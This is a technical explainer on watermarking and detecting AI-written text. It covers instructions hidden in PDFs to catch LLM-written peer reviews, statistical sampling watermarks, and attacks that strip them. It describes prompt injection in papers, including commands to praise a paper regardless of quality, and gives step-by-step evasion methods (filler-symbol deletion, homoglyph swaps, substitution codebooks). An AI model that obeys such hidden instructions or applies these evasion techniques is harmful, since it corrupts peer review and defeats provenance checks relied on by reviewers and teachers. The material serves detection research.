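The papers were a random sample of ICLR 2024 submissions. Tests of white text and French used 100 papers, and tests of the font and all tests in ChatGPT's web application used 30. The table shows how often the mark appeared in the review.

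| Hiding place and mark | GPT-4o, web | GPT-4o, API | o1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White text, citation | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| White text, opening | 89% | 80% | 89% | 96% | 83% |
| White text, term | 91% | 82% | 45% | 95% | 85% |
| French, citation | 97% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| French, opening | 5% | 27% | 1% | 25% | 21% |
| French, term | 3% | 0% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
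| Font, citation | 100% | 87% | 100% | 3% | 57% |
| Font, opening | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Font, term | 100% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 60% |

A surname and a year survive translation from French, but an exact phrase often doesn't. When Rao and colleagues accepted openings that were 80% similar, the success rate in French rose to 34–40% on the four setups they rescored. The font almost never worked on Gemini, perhaps because Gemini reads the displayed page rather than the stored text.

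They also tried replacing the readable instruction with a string of apparent nonsense, which a search algorithm had tuned to produce the citation. On two older open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, the mark appeared in 85% to 100% of reviews at the end of the search. The algorithm needs access to the model's parameters, so it is unclear whether this would work on closed models such as ChatGPT.

### Limiting false accusations

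A conference checks thousands of reviews at once, so even a small error rate can produce many false accusations. Rao and colleagues therefore limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of accusing even one honest reviewer. The organisers pick each paper's mark at random from a fixed list, so an honest reviewer can match it only by luck. As with the random acrostic, the limit holds however the reviewer writes.

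The number of false accusations depends heavily on the length of the list of possible marks. Rao and colleagues searched 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT existed, for every possible mark. The average review contained 4.6 of the 1,000 technical terms, so if the organisers had planted a random term in each paper, about 46 honest reviewers would have matched theirs by accident. The possible citations appeared only about 320 times across all the reviews. Dividing by the 109,989 possible citations gives 0.003 expected false accusations, so the chance of making any is at most 0.003.

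When this cap is too high, the procedure discards the reviews that contain the most candidates, and the candidates that appear in the most reviews, until the cap meets the target. It does so before using the record of which mark the organisers planted in which paper, since otherwise the choice of what to discard could bias the result. Rao and colleagues added 100 marked reviews to the ICLR 2021 set and limited the family-wise error rate to 1%. The procedure detected all 100 when the marks were citations, 6 when they were openings and none when they were technical terms, and it flagged no honest reviewer.

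### Use at conferences in 2026

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used the method in 2026. It assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to write the review or suggest its main points.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe the operation from the organisers' side in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They compiled 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF to use both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

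The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. A person checked each one, partly to avoid penalising reviewers who had merely mentioned the hidden text. ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person reviewing on each paper's behalf had broken the rule. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

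They also acknowledge that the mark is easy to evade and that people knew about it for almost the entire review period. The mark may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* that 165 of 732 Policy A reviewers (22.5%) admitted in an anonymous survey after the conference that they had used a language model. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentage, which counts reviews under both policies. Many of these reviewers had only polished their own text or asked about the paper, which would usually leave no mark. ICML 2027 has dropped the ban and applies Policy B to every paper.

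NeurIPS, a third large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found them because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the text visible. He assumed the authors were trying to manipulate reviews and rejected the paper, but withdrew the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers have been telling reviewers who notice the instructions not to penalise the papers.

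Another reviewer, Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was assigned. If the phrases were also the same, the guarantee against false accusations would not apply, because it depends on drawing phrases at random separately for each paper. One of the phrases was "This work addresses the central challenge", which a person could easily write. Auer objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, a co-author of the Rao study who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted reviews.

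Teachers can use the same idea. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes a tool that writes an instruction in invisible Unicode characters and attaches it to an assignment. A student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot pastes the instruction too. The tool includes a short reminder about academic integrity that the teacher can't switch off.

### Reviewers who look for the mark

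Rao and colleagues tested several things a wary reviewer might do. When they asked GPT-4o whether a paper contained hidden text that would influence a review, it detected 19% of the instructions for citations, 9% of those for terms and 3% of those for openings. In some cases where it detected the instruction, it still added the watermark when then asked for a review.

A reviewer might also cut off the last page, where the instruction usually appears. Placing the instruction in the middle of the paper avoids this but makes it less effective. On GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 87% to 46% when the font hid an instruction to include a specific citation, and from 80% to 21% when white text hid an instruction to begin with a specific opening.

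When another model paraphrased the review, 94% to 100% of citations and 81% to 95% of technical terms survived, but none of the openings did. These figures apply to a reviewer who doesn't know what to remove. A reviewer who reads the hidden text can delete a fake citation in seconds without harming the review, whereas removing a pattern spread over hundreds of words means rewriting much of the text. The tests also didn't include a reviewer who tells the model to ignore any instructions in the document. That would probably work well on a model with an instruction hierarchy, since the user outranks the document.

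### Marking the choice of facts

A paraphrase changes words but should keep the facts. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SEMTRACE*, therefore put the mark in which facts a review mentions. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts true statements from the paper, and software discards those that are repetitive, poorly supported or likely to sway the verdict. It gives preference to facts that ordinary reviews rarely mention.
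2. The software arranges 24 of these facts in 12 pairs and selects one from each pair. The 12 choices form the paper's code.
3. An invisible instruction in the PDF tells the model to work the selected facts into the review without changing its judgement of the paper.
4. The detector uses a second model to decide which fact from each pair the review supports. It skips pairs where the evidence is missing or unclear, and it needs at least eight clear pairs to score a review. The score is the number of matches with the code minus the number of mismatches.

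The code alone is fairly weak evidence. If a review happened to reveal a choice in eight pairs, and each choice had a 50% chance of matching the code, the chance of all eight matching would be 1 in 256. Most of the evidence comes from how rarely the facts appear in unmarked reviews, which revealed a choice in fewer than 1.5 of the 12 pairs, compared with about 10.8 for marked reviews.

The detector caught 100% of marked reviews of ICML 2023 papers and 98% of those of ICLR 2024 papers, at thresholds that flagged no unmarked reviews. After a plain paraphrase, it caught 68% and 92%. Oddly, it caught more, 98% and 94%, when Zhang and colleagues warned the paraphrasing model that the text might carry an unknown watermark. That model didn't know the facts or the code, so the result is weak evidence of how the watermark would hold up against a reviewer who has read the instruction and can cut the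 selected facts.

The results are preliminary. A single model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote all the reviews, using a fixed layout that gave each selected fact its own place. The unmarked reviews came from the same model, so the experiment didn't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag a review by a human who mentions obscure details.

### Obeying the mark means obeying an injection

All these hidden marks depend on the model following instructions hidden in a document, a weakness that providers are trying to fix. A model that follows OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, should ignore an instruction buried in a PDF. Providers have reason to fix this because hidden instructions can also be used to manipulate models. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, Torrielli (2025) hid commands in 100 computer science papers, such as to praise the paper regardless of its quality, and uploaded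 them to ChatGPT and Gemini. The models followed the commands 78% of the time. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that similar prompts have also appeared in published papers.

Conference rules can distinguish between these uses by their purpose. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors from inserting text to manipulate language models, but in February 2026 ICML announced that it wouldn't penalise authors whose prompts only try to detect AI-written reviews. A model can't easily make that distinction, because it receives the organisers' text and the authors' text in the same file and can't verify who wrote which. Even Auer, an experienced reviewer, got it wrong. A model could in principle follow harmless requests to include a phrase and refuse requests for praise, but it would have to judge every hidden command by its content, and ignoring them all is safer.

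As models get better at resisting prompt injection, hidden marks in documents should stop working. The evidence so far doesn't show how fast this is happening. White-text citations worked 98.6% of the time on average in Rao and colleagues' tests, and ICML reported more than 80% for most models in 2026, but the two used different marks and models.

The same training should help an operator who puts a watermark instruction in the system prompt, although some models will still follow the user's instructions over the operator's. Liu and colleagues expected instructed watermarks to become more promising as models grow more capable. This seems more likely to hold for instructions in system prompts than for those in documents.

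### Adding the mark in a separate step

A provider can keep the user's prompt from conflicting with the watermark instruction by having one model answer and a second model add the watermark. *POSTMARK* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind. The second model still follows a written instruction, but its input doesn't include the user's prompt, so a request to leave out watermarks never reaches it. The user can influence this step only through the first model's output.

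PostMark chooses which words to insert based on what the text is about. It first converts the finished text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A secret table, which serves as the key, randomly assigns each word in a large vocabulary the embedding of an unrelated document. PostMark picks the words whose assigned embeddings are closest to the text's, then keeps those whose real meanings fit the text best. The second model rewrites the text to include them. In the main experiments, the number of inserted words was 12% of the text's length, or 30 words for a 250-word answer.

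To check a passage, the detector computes the passage's embedding, derives a word list from the same table, and counts how many of those words, or close synonyms, appear. A paraphrase should hardly change the meaning, so the detector should derive nearly the same list. On encyclopedia-style text from GPT-4, PostMark detected 99.4% of watermarked passages at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 59.4% after GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased them sentence by sentence.

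PostMark adds words to a finished text, so it can work even when the first model had little choice of words. Chang and colleagues found that it held up better than most rival methods when entropy was low. But the insertions often make the text longer, which could break a word limit that the first model had kept. In their evaluation, people couldn't reliably pick out the inserted words, but PostMark made the text less factually accurate, as did the other relatively robust watermarks in the study.

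## How a statistical watermark is built into word choice and detected

The provider's sampling code adds a statistical watermark, so unlike an instructed watermark, it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a scheme that many later ones build on. At every position, the code sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the green ones more likely.

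Suppose a model has written "The weather today is cold and", and the next word will be "overcast" with 80% probability or "gray" with 20%. (The blogger Sean Goedecke uses the same odds to explain watermarking.) This example is enough to compare all the main schemes.

### Green and red tokens

The sampling code goes through four steps for each token:

1. It takes the seed window, which in the simplest version is just the preceding token ("and"), and combines it with the key in a hash function. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
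2. It seeds a random number generator with that number and uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list makes up a fixed share g of the vocabulary, often half.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax function to the new scores and draws a token as usual.

With δ = 2, each green token's weight in the softmax grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If "overcast" is green and "gray" is red, the probability of "overcast" rises from 80% to 97%. If the colours are reversed, it falls to 35%. If both words have the same colour, it stays at 80%. Over the four equally likely colourings, the probability of "overcast" averages 73%, so the model's second choice becomes somewhat more common than it would be without the watermark.

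Kirchenbauer and colleagues also analysed a stricter version, in which the code never draws a red token. This version is very easy to detect, because a person has only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of writing 16 tokens in a row without a red one. But it would forbid "Obama" after "Barack" half the time. Adding a constant to the green tokens' scores instead avoids this problem. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and happens to be red, its probability stays above 99%.

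To check a text, the detector goes through it token by token, rebuilds each green list from the key and the seed window, and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. It then computes the same z-score as for an instructed watermark, with green tokens in place of matching words:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the number of tokens scored. When g = 0.5, 200 tokens of unmarked text would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A 200-token passage with 130 green tokens therefore has z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach roughly once in 90,000 passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged text when z exceeded 4, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.003%.

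They had a small model, OPT-1.3B, continue about 500 news texts for 200 tokens each, with g = 0.5 and δ = 2. The watermarked passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. It caught all 375 passages with the highest entropy, so every miss came from the most predictable quarter. In the missed passages, the model had typically reproduced memorised human writing nearly word for word.

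As with instructed watermarks, repeated words make false positives more common than you would expect from the z-score. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name 20 times gets 20 green tokens from one random assignment. The detector can correct for this by counting each word pair only once.

A wider seed window also helps, because longer sequences repeat less often. It makes the pattern harder to learn from samples, too, because there are far more possible windows than single tokens. But it also makes the watermark more fragile. Changing one token can affect two scores when the window is one token wide (its own and the next token's), and five when the window is four tokens wide.

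### One green list for every position

In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) removed the seed window. Their scheme, Unigram, uses the key to split the vocabulary once, so "overcast" is either always green or always red. The scores and the z-score work as before.

In Unigram, changing a word affects only that word's own score. Zhao and colleagues proved that Unigram can therefore withstand twice as many edits as the scheme with a one-token window. Reordering the text does not weaken the watermark, and neither does asking the model to put an extra symbol between words and deleting it later.

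The fixed list is easier to learn, however. Someone who collects enough marked text can compare its word frequencies with those of ordinary writing and see which words are too common. Zhao and colleagues accept this risk, arguing that an attacker without access to the original model would find the weakness surprisingly hard to exploit and that a provider can replace the list from time to time.

Repeated words are also a bigger problem in Unigram. In a 200-token article that uses "penguin" 20 times, a green "penguin" gives 10 more green tokens than expected, which raises z by about 1.4 on its own. With a seed window, the colour of "penguin" would depend on what came before it, and most of this effect would average out. Unigram's guarantee against false positives therefore depends on how varied the text is as well as how long it is.

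### Drawing with keyed random numbers

Green lists change the model's word probabilities, even when averaged over all keys. Other schemes leave the average probabilities unchanged, and researchers call these distortion-free or unbiased. Anthropic traces these schemes to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

In Aaronson's method, the key and the seed window determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The code then picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. "Overcast" has a probability of 0.8 and "gray" has 0.2, so their exponents are 1.25 and 5. If R is 0.6 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "gray", then "overcast" scores 0.6^1.25, or 0.53, and "gray" scores 0.8^5, or 0.33, so the code picks "overcast". If R for "gray" were 0.9, "gray" would score 0.59 and the code would pick it instead.

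The exponents preserve the odds. "Gray" is chosen only if its number exceeds the fourth root of the number for "overcast". Averaged over all possible values r of the number for "overcast", the chance of this is 1 − ∫₀¹ r^(1/4) dr = 1 − 4/5, or exactly 20%.

The winning token tends to have a high number, R, and *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a detector tests for this. For each token, the detector recomputes R and adds −ln(1 − R) to a running total. In unmarked text the numbers are unrelated to the words, and each token adds 1 on average. If every choice in a marked text were between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20%, each token would add about 1.38 on average. After 200 tokens the total would be about 275, while only about one in a hundred unmarked passages of that length would reach 234.

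But once the provider has fixed the key, the method is deterministic, so a user who asks for another reply to the same prompt gets an identical one. The model can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated seed window produces the same numbers and often the same next word.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024, and Anthropic says that Claude's watermark is a version of it. Its seed window is the four preceding tokens. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament among the candidates, rather than by a single number assigned to each.

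In a tournament with a single round, the code draws two candidates from the model's distribution, and both may be the same word. The key and the seed window assign every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. If the model gives "gray" a probability of 20% and "overcast" 80%, both candidates are "overcast" 64% of the time. When "gray" has a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "gray" wins in all other cases, so its probability rises to 36%. When "gray" has a 0 and "overcast" a 1, "gray" wins only if both candidates are "gray", which happens 4% of the time. When the two words have equal values, the probability of "gray" stays at 20%. The four possible assignments are equally likely, so the average probability of "gray" is still 20%.

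The published system uses 30 rounds, with new zeros and ones for each. Running the tournament literally would require over a billion candidates per token, so the code computes the final probabilities directly. The detector looks up the 30 values for each token in the text. About half of these values are ones in unmarked text, and the share is higher in watermarked text. In the single-round example, the winning word has a value of one 58% of the time.

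Each round also leaves less of the choice to chance. After 30 rounds, the key usually determines almost entirely whether the model writes "overcast" or "gray". *Improve the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) reports that, in general, a distortion-free watermark is strongest when the key completely determines each token, and that both Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text can reach that strength. A provider that wants more varied output has to accept weaker evidence that the text is watermarked.

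### textGrain's entropy budget

textGrain, which OpenAI released in October 2026, makes this exchange explicit. The provider sets a budget, β, which is the largest fraction of each token's entropy that the mark may remove. With β = 0 there is no watermark, and a higher β gives the key more influence.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes a watermark that uses the key and the seed window to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random scores, with one row for each block and several columns. The code spreads each block's probability across the columns, putting as much as it can into cells with high scores. Each row must add up to the probability the model gave that block, and all columns must have the same total. The code then uses the key to select a column, draws a block using the probabilities in that column, and draws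 a word from that block using the model's own probabilities.

For the weather sentence, suppose there are two columns and each word has a block to itself. "Overcast" has a high score in column 1 and "gray" has a high score in column 2. The code might divide the probabilities like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| gray | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

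If the key selects column 1, "overcast" has a 90% chance (45 out of 50), and if it selects column 2, a 70% chance. The average is still 80%. The entropy of the choice falls from 0.722 bits to an average of 0.675, so the watermark uses about 6.5% of it. The remaining randomness is drawn again each time, so a user who repeats a prompt can get a different answer.

The next table compares the probability of "overcast" under the four schemes. With the green list and the single tournament round, half of all keys favour neither word and leave the probability at 80%.

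| Scheme | Key favours "overcast" | Key favours "gray" | Average over keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 97% | 35% | 73% |
| Aaronson's random numbers | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| SynthID-Text, one round | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| textGrain, 6.5% budget | 90% | 70% | 80% |

The last column is an average, which matters because a provider uses the same key for a long time. The odds change at any single position, but a reader can't notice because the next position has a different seed window, which may favour the other word. Repeated windows, which are common in code, are again the exception. SynthID-Text handles them by switching to ordinary random draws when a window recurs in the same reply.

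The right budget depends on the language. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical report, told Fan Xiaoli in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026) that settings tuned on English can't simply carry over to Chinese, because the two languages differ in vocabulary and in how much choice a writer has. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as still at an early stage, with significant limitations.

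### TextSeal and TextSeal2

Meta's researchers kept Aaronson's method and looked for other ways to restore variety. TextSeal uses two keys and picks one at random for each token, so a user who repeats a prompt gets a different reply.

The detector has no record of how the coin landed, so it computes the score under both keys and averages them. Only one of the two scores carries signal, so averaging halves the signal but reduces the random variation only by a factor of √2. In the 80/20 example, marked text of 200 tokens scores about 5.3 standard deviations above the unmarked average with a single key, and about 3.8 with two. The detector needs twice as much text to make up the difference.

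TextSeal2, released in October 2026, merges the keys into one before drawing each token. Each key gives every candidate a number from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the code adds the two numbers and divides by √2 so that the result has the same distribution. It then mixes in fresh random noise. A setting called ρ controls how much the keys affect the choice, from not at all at ρ = 0 to completely at ρ = 1. The detector can compute the merged number for every token, so it no longer has to average a useful score with a useless one. Meta can also publish one key, which lets anyone run a weaker test, and keep the other for the full test.

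The other improvement concerns speculative decoding, a common way to make models faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, keeps those that fit its own distribution and replaces the first that doesn't. In earlier schemes the replacement tokens, about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, lost the mark or carried it under a different key. TextSeal2 treats Aaronson's rule as a race in which each candidate token runs a distance of −ln R at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish becomes the next token. When the large model rejects a draft, the distances the losing candidates had left are as random as new ones, but the key still determines them. The code can therefore choose the replacement by a second race over those distances, so the replacement also carries the mark.

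Meta's researchers compared the schemes on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with settings that gave equally varied answers. The table shows the share of 200-token answers that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Scheme | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

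With ordinary decoding, the differences between TextSeal2, textGrain and SynthID-Text are within the margin of error. The right-hand column shows a real advantage, although Meta's researchers were testing their own scheme. The advantage also depends on how each scheme handles rejected drafts. textGrain has its own method for speculative decoding, which raised its detection rate to 84% but reduced the number of tokens the model kept per round by about 5%.

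### Why short and predictable text carries little signal

A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage because z grows with the square root of the length, so quadrupling the length doubles z. A watermarked reply of two or three sentences will often stay below the threshold even if nobody has edited it.

Entropy determines how much evidence each token adds. The following table assumes the green-list scheme with g = 0.5 and δ = 2, and the same kind of choice at every position. The last column gives the length at which the average z-score reaches 4, so the detector catches about half of passages.

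| Choice at every position | Green tokens | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Many equally likely words | 88% | 28 tokens |
| Two words, 50% and 50% | 69% | 111 tokens |
| Two words, 80% and 20% | 65% | 169 tokens |
| Two words, 99% and 1% | 52% | about 13,800 tokens |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a general version of this using spike entropy, which is the sum of p/(1 + zp) over all candidates. Here z is a constant that depends on g and δ, not the z-score. Spike entropy is lowest when one word has all the probability. With the settings in the table, the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.88 times the average spike entropy. That average was 0.807 in their news texts, so the expected count is at least 142 green tokens out of 200. The actual average was 159.5. For completely predictable text, the formula gives 50%, the same as for text without a watermark.

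TextSeal2 proves that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes from the choice of that token. A false-positive rate of one in a thousand requires about 10 bits of evidence. If every choice is 80/20 and the key decides it completely, each token supplies 0.72 bits, so even an ideal detector needs about 14 tokens. The usual method of summing scores needs about 80, partly because it doesn't use the model's probabilities. With the 6.5% budget in the textGrain example, the minimum rises to more than 200 tokens. If each token is as predictable as "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is", even a watermark that used all the entropy would need almost 900.

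### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

Most text mixes free choices with forced ones, and the forced ones only add noise. Suppose a 200-token passage of code contains 50 free choices, of which 40 are green, and 150 forced ones, of which 75 are green. The total is 115 green tokens, and z is 2.1. If the detector ignores the forced tokens, it counts 40 green tokens against 25 expected by chance, and z is 4.2. z doubles because the surplus is still 15 tokens but the noise is half as large.

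A detector can do this more smoothly by giving each token a weight W that rises with its entropy. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, adapted the z-score accordingly:

z = (sum of W over green tokens − g × sum of W) / √(g (1 − g) × sum of W²)

They calculated the effect of this weighting on 200-token passages with low entropy, at a false-positive rate of 2.28%. The ordinary z-score would miss 84.1% of marked passages. Dropping every token below an entropy threshold, which left 24 of the 200 tokens, would reduce this to 41.7%, and weighting would reduce it to 33.4%. The calculation uses Kirchenbauer and colleagues' lower bound for the number of green tokens, so all three methods would probably miss fewer passages in practice. The ranking still makes sense, because a threshold counts a token just above it as much as a completely free choice,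 while weighting counts that token less.

The detector now needs a language model to estimate the entropy at each position. Running the original model is slow, and letting outsiders run it could expose it, so *Invisible Entropy* (2025) proposes a scheme that doesn't use the original model. TextSeal's detector estimates entropy with a smaller model from the same family. It gives each token a weight, from 0.1 for the most predictable token in a text to 1 for the least predictable, so that no token is ignored.

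### The best test for textGrain

OpenAI's detector for textGrain adds up token scores the same way Aaronson's does. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee asked whether a different test could find watermarks that the sum misses, particularly after a person has edited the text.

They consider increasingly long texts with an increasingly faint mark. In a text of n tokens, about 1/n^p of the tokens still carry the mark after editing, and the chance that the model chooses a word other than its most likely one is about 1/n^q. A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. With Aaronson's method, detection is possible in sufficiently long texts if 2p + q is less than 1. With textGrain, p + q must be less than 1/2, which is stricter whenever q is above zero. In unedited text, for example, the chance of a less likely word can shrink almost as fast as 1/n under Aaronson's method,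 but must shrink more slowly than 1/√n under textGrain.

The reason is that textGrain's table has so few columns. Suppose "gray" has a probability of 1%. Under Aaronson's method it appears only if its number is very high (0.99 on average), so a single "gray" is strong evidence of the key. With two columns of equal size, textGrain can at most double the probability of a word, from 1% to 2%, so a single "gray" is only weak evidence, however large the budget. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee confirm that the columns are the cause by constructing a simple scheme that removes the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain doesn't. Adding columns would help up to a point, but the code would have to fill and solve a larger table for every token.

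With a fixed number of columns, which is textGrain's default, the sum detects the mark wherever detection is possible. But when a fixed fraction of the mark survives editing, the sum's miss rate falls more slowly with text length than the most efficient test's does.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee therefore propose a scan. The detector converts each token's score into a p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. In 200 unmarked tokens, about 100 should have p-values below 1/2, about 50 below 1/4, and about 25 below 1/8. The scan compares the actual counts with these at many levels, finds the clearest excess, and corrects for having checked more than one level. A few very high scores stand out at the lowest levels, whereas summing scores over the whole text would dilute them. The scan uses the same inputs as OpenAI's detector, keeps false positives below the chosen rate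 at any length, and reaches the best possible rate of improvement. It is unclear how many more 200-token replies it would catch, because the results concern long texts and assume that every scored position has fresh random numbers.

### What a prompt can change

Users can't switch off any of these schemes through the prompt. If a user writes "do not watermark your answer", the model may generate a reply that agrees or claims to have complied, but the sampling code receives only the model's scores and the recent tokens, so it still applies the key.

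The prompt changes the text that the watermark acts on. Asking for one sentence instead of an essay produces fewer tokens, and dictating the exact wording leaves almost no word choices for the key to influence.

Entropy weighting can't correct for this unless the detector has the prompt, which it normally doesn't. If a user pastes in a page of their own writing and asks the model to copy it, every word is almost certain given the prompt and carries almost no watermark. A model that estimates entropy from the copy alone will rate many of those words as uncertain, because other words would have fitted, and the detector will give them the highest weight.

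## Prompts that weaken a watermark while the text is written

A user who can't switch off a watermark can ask the model to alter the text in a way that is easy to undo, then undo it. In January 2023 the prompt engineer Riley Goodside pointed out that a model could write an emoji after every word and the user could then delete the emojis. Researchers call this the emoji attack or the pineapple attack, since almost any filler works. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described such requests as the strongest tools against watermarks they knew of.

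### Why deleting symbols erases the mark

Suppose a model with a one-token seed window writes the weather sentence with a star after every word: "The ★ weather ★ today ★ is ★ cold ★ and ★ overcast ★". Once the user deletes the stars, the sentence reads normally, but every word after the first follows a different token than it did during generation.

| Word | Token before it during writing | Token before it after deletion |
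|---|---|---|
| weather | ★ | The |
| cold | ★ | is |
| overcast | ★ | and |

The sampling code coloured "overcast" and the other candidate words using the green list that the key produces for a star. But the detector checks "overcast" against the list for "and", where it has an even chance of being green. The stars carried almost no evidence of the watermark, because the model had to write them.

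A marked passage of 200 words might contain 160 green words, which gives a z-score of 8.5. After the deletion, the detector finds about 100, as it would in human writing, so z averages zero and exceeds 4 only about once in 30,000 passages. Someone who swaps words blindly has to change much of a text to achieve this, but here the user keeps every word the model chose.

A wider seed window doesn't help. With SynthID-Text's window of four tokens, the seed for each word comes from two stars and two words, but once the user deletes the stars, the detector computes it from four words. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) conclude in *MARKMYWORDS* that the attack defeats every scheme whose random numbers depend on the preceding text, including Aaronson's. A little signal can survive inside long words. If the model writes "overcast" as "over" and "cast", no star separates the two tokens, so a one-token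 window still gives "cast" the right seed. But the ends of words are often predictable and carry little of the mark.

A user can also disguise the text by changing its spelling. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe asking a model to replace the Latin "i" with a Cyrillic letter that looks like it, then changing the letter back. Words with unusual letters split into different tokens. "Lighthouse", for example, goes from two tokens to nine when Cyrillic characters replace its "i" and "s". Restoring the normal spelling therefore changes both the tokens and the seeds.

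### A fixed green list, and codes that defeat it

Unigram has no seed window, so deleting the stars does not affect it. Unigram's designers, Zhao and colleagues, found a problem only when the filler is still in the text the detector reads, because one word then makes up half of the passage and its colour dominates the count.

They solve this by counting each distinct token once. The table gives z-scores for 200 words with "pineapple" after each one, assuming that the passage has 120 different words and that 80% of the words are green in marked text and 50% in human text.

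| Text and method | "Pineapple" is green | "Pineapple" is red |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, every token counted | 16.0 | −4.0 |
| Human, every token counted | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| Marked, each distinct token counted once | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Human, each distinct token counted once | 0.1 | −0.1 |

A user can get around this correction by asking for a different filler after every word, such as successive entries from the vocabulary. About half of the fillers will be green, so they don't cause false alarms, but they dilute the watermark. Zhao and colleagues expect only a slight loss of detection. In the example above, 200 different fillers would reduce z to about 4.0, the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. If the user deletes the fillers, z returns to 6.6.

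A substitution code is more damaging. The prompt contains a codebook that replaces every token with another, the model writes its answer in code, and the user decodes it. If "pineapple" stands for "overcast", the colour of "pineapple" influences what the model writes, but the detector checks the colour of "overcast", which is unrelated. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats every scheme, including theirs.

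They see no real risk that anyone will use it, because the model would have to write in a way far removed from its training and the text would probably be poor. They made that judgement in 2023, and models have since become much better at following unusual instructions. A code that covered only some of the words would be easier to follow but would leave part of the watermark in place. If every token is counted, the code would have to cover more than half of the 200 words to bring z below 4.

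### Whether a detector can guess the disguise

If the detector were told that the user had deleted stars, it could put them back and recover every seed. Without that information, it could still try many possibilities, such as 1,000 symbols in three arrangements each. Each of these 3,000 tests gives human text another chance to score highly by luck, so the threshold would have to rise from 4 to about 5.6 to keep the overall false-positive rate at one in 30,000. The 200-word passage with a z-score of 8.5 would still exceed that threshold. In general, the detector would need about twice as much text as it needs without the attack.

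The user can respond by having the model insert less regular filler, for example ten different symbols in an order the detector can't predict. With a one-token window, the detector can score each word under all ten green lists and average the results, but only one of the ten carries any signal, so the detector needs ten times as much text. With a four-token window, two unknown symbols affect each seed, which gives 100 combinations, so the detector needs 100 times as much text.

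The detector can also search for some simple codes. If the code moves every token a fixed number of places along a vocabulary of 250,000, the detector can try every shift with a threshold of about 6.3. It can't search arbitrary codebooks this way because there are far too many. Finding one that fits also wouldn't show that the text was watermarked, since some codebook would turn the words of almost any human text into green ones.

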